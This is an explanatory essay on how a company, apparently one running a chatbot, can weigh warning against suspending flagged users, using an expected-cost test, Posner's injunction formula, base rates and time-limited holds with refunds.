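A company that warns first may give a violator time to do harm, and one that acts first may penalise an innocent person unheard. A simple test compares the expected cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that the flag is correct, *H* the harm that a warning period would allow if it is, and *E* the cost to an innocent person of a penalty without a hearing. The company should act first only if

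*qH* > (1 − *q*)*E*.

Suppose a company is 90% sure that a freelance programmer has broken a minor rule, and we measure harm in hours of people's time. A warning period would allow two more hours of harm if the programmer did break the rule, and a wrongful suspension would take 30 hours of work from the programmer. The expected harm is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 hours if the company warns first and 0.1 × 30 = 3 hours if it suspends without warning. The company should therefore warn the programmer first, even though it is probably right about the violation.

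Now suppose the company is only 50% sure that the user is about to break into a clinic's computers, but the break-in would take the staff 1,000 hours to repair. Warning first has an expected loss of 500 hours, and acting first only 15. The company should act first, even though it may well be wrong about the user.

American judges use similar reasoning when deciding whether to make an order before trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986), a manufacturer of surgical staplers tried to drop its distributor, which asked the court to keep the contract in force until the trial. Judge Posner reasoned that a judge with an incomplete record should minimize the expected harm from a mistake. The court should therefore grant the order if the harm to the applicant from refusing it, multiplied by the chance that the applicant is right, exceeds the harm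 to the other side from granting it, multiplied by the chance that the applicant is wrong.

Posner offered the formula as an aid, not a "quantitative straitjacket". *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a 1987 article, still called for courts to resist any further attempt to quantify civil procedure. Although made-up numbers can make a guess look scientific, a company that decides whether to warn people is already making this comparison, and people can challenge its estimates more easily if it writes them down.

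*H* is only the extra harm that the warning allows, so it doesn't include harm the company can prevent by refusing requests in the meantime. Both estimates need some care because the company has a reason to overestimate *H* and underestimate *E*, which falls on someone else.

The test also assumes that a warning would let every innocent person clear themselves. In the earlier illustration, only 24% of wrongly accused people could. At that rate, the expected saving from warning the programmer falls from 3 hours to about 0.7, and the test favours immediate suspension. Even then, the company would do better to write a clearer notice than to send none.

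The test doesn't account for rights. In the clinic example, it favours acting whenever *q* is above about 3%. Acting on 1,000 similar flags at that level would suspend 970 innocent people to stop 30 violators. The total harm would be slightly lower, at 29,100 hours instead of 30,000, but the 970 could fairly object that nobody should be penalised on such weak evidence. A company can respect that objection by setting a minimum level of confidence for any penalty, however serious the possible harm. Below that minimum, it could still refuse dangerous requests.

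Repeated offences also complicate the test. Someone who ignored a clear warning last month has already had a chance to change, so there is less reason to warn them again. But repeated flags aren't always new evidence. In the original base-rate calculation, about 9% of flagged users had broken the rule. If a second flag were independent of the first, about 91% of people flagged twice would have broken it. If the filter is reacting again to the hobbyist's work on the same router, the figure stays at 9%. A company that suspends people after a fixed number of flags could easily mistake someone with a long project for a persistent violator.

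### Can a temporary hold reduce both risks?

So far the test has compared only two choices. A company can also briefly pause the risky activity, tell the user why at once, and decide on a penalty after hearing from them. The pause lowers *H* because a violator can't continue, and it lowers *E* because an innocent user loses less and can recover what they lost.

Suppose a hold prevents 98% of the harm a warning period would allow, and delays an innocent user by two hours. The table compares the expected losses in the two earlier examples.

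| Case | Warn and leave access open | Suspend without a hearing | Temporary hold with prompt reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor breach, 90% sure | 1.8 hours | 3 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Possible attack on a clinic, 50% sure | 500 hours | 15 hours | 11 hours |

The hold is the best option in both cases, but only if the decision comes quickly. If an innocent user loses two hours a day to it, after 15 days it has done as much damage as the 30-hour suspension. Giving reasons promptly also helps keep the hold short, because the hobbyist can't help end a hold she doesn't understand.

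American civil courts have a similar procedure. A judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but only if the applicant shows that irreparable harm would probably occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the court shouldn't require notice. The order normally expires within 14 days, and the other side can ask the judge to end it sooner.

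Companies could copy the expiry date. A hold on the hobbyist's requests for exploits might end automatically after two days unless a reviewer read her reply and recorded a reason to extend the hold. With no expiry date, the company could leave her waiting indefinitely without ever deciding that she had broken a rule.

When explaining a hold would endanger an investigation, the company may have to delay the explanation, but it can still limit how long the hold lasts. British banks that ask the authorities for permission to make a suspicious payment may go ahead if they hear nothing for seven working days. A refusal normally blocks the payment for up to another 31 days, unless a court extends the period. The customer may not know the reason for the delay, but officials can't prolong it indefinitely by failing to act.

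Courts also make someone pay for mistakes. The distributor in the stapler case had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the order turned out to be wrong. A chatbot company could similarly refund subscription fees for the days of a mistaken hold, and perhaps add a fixed payment for people who lost work. This would also give the company a financial reason to review holds quickly.
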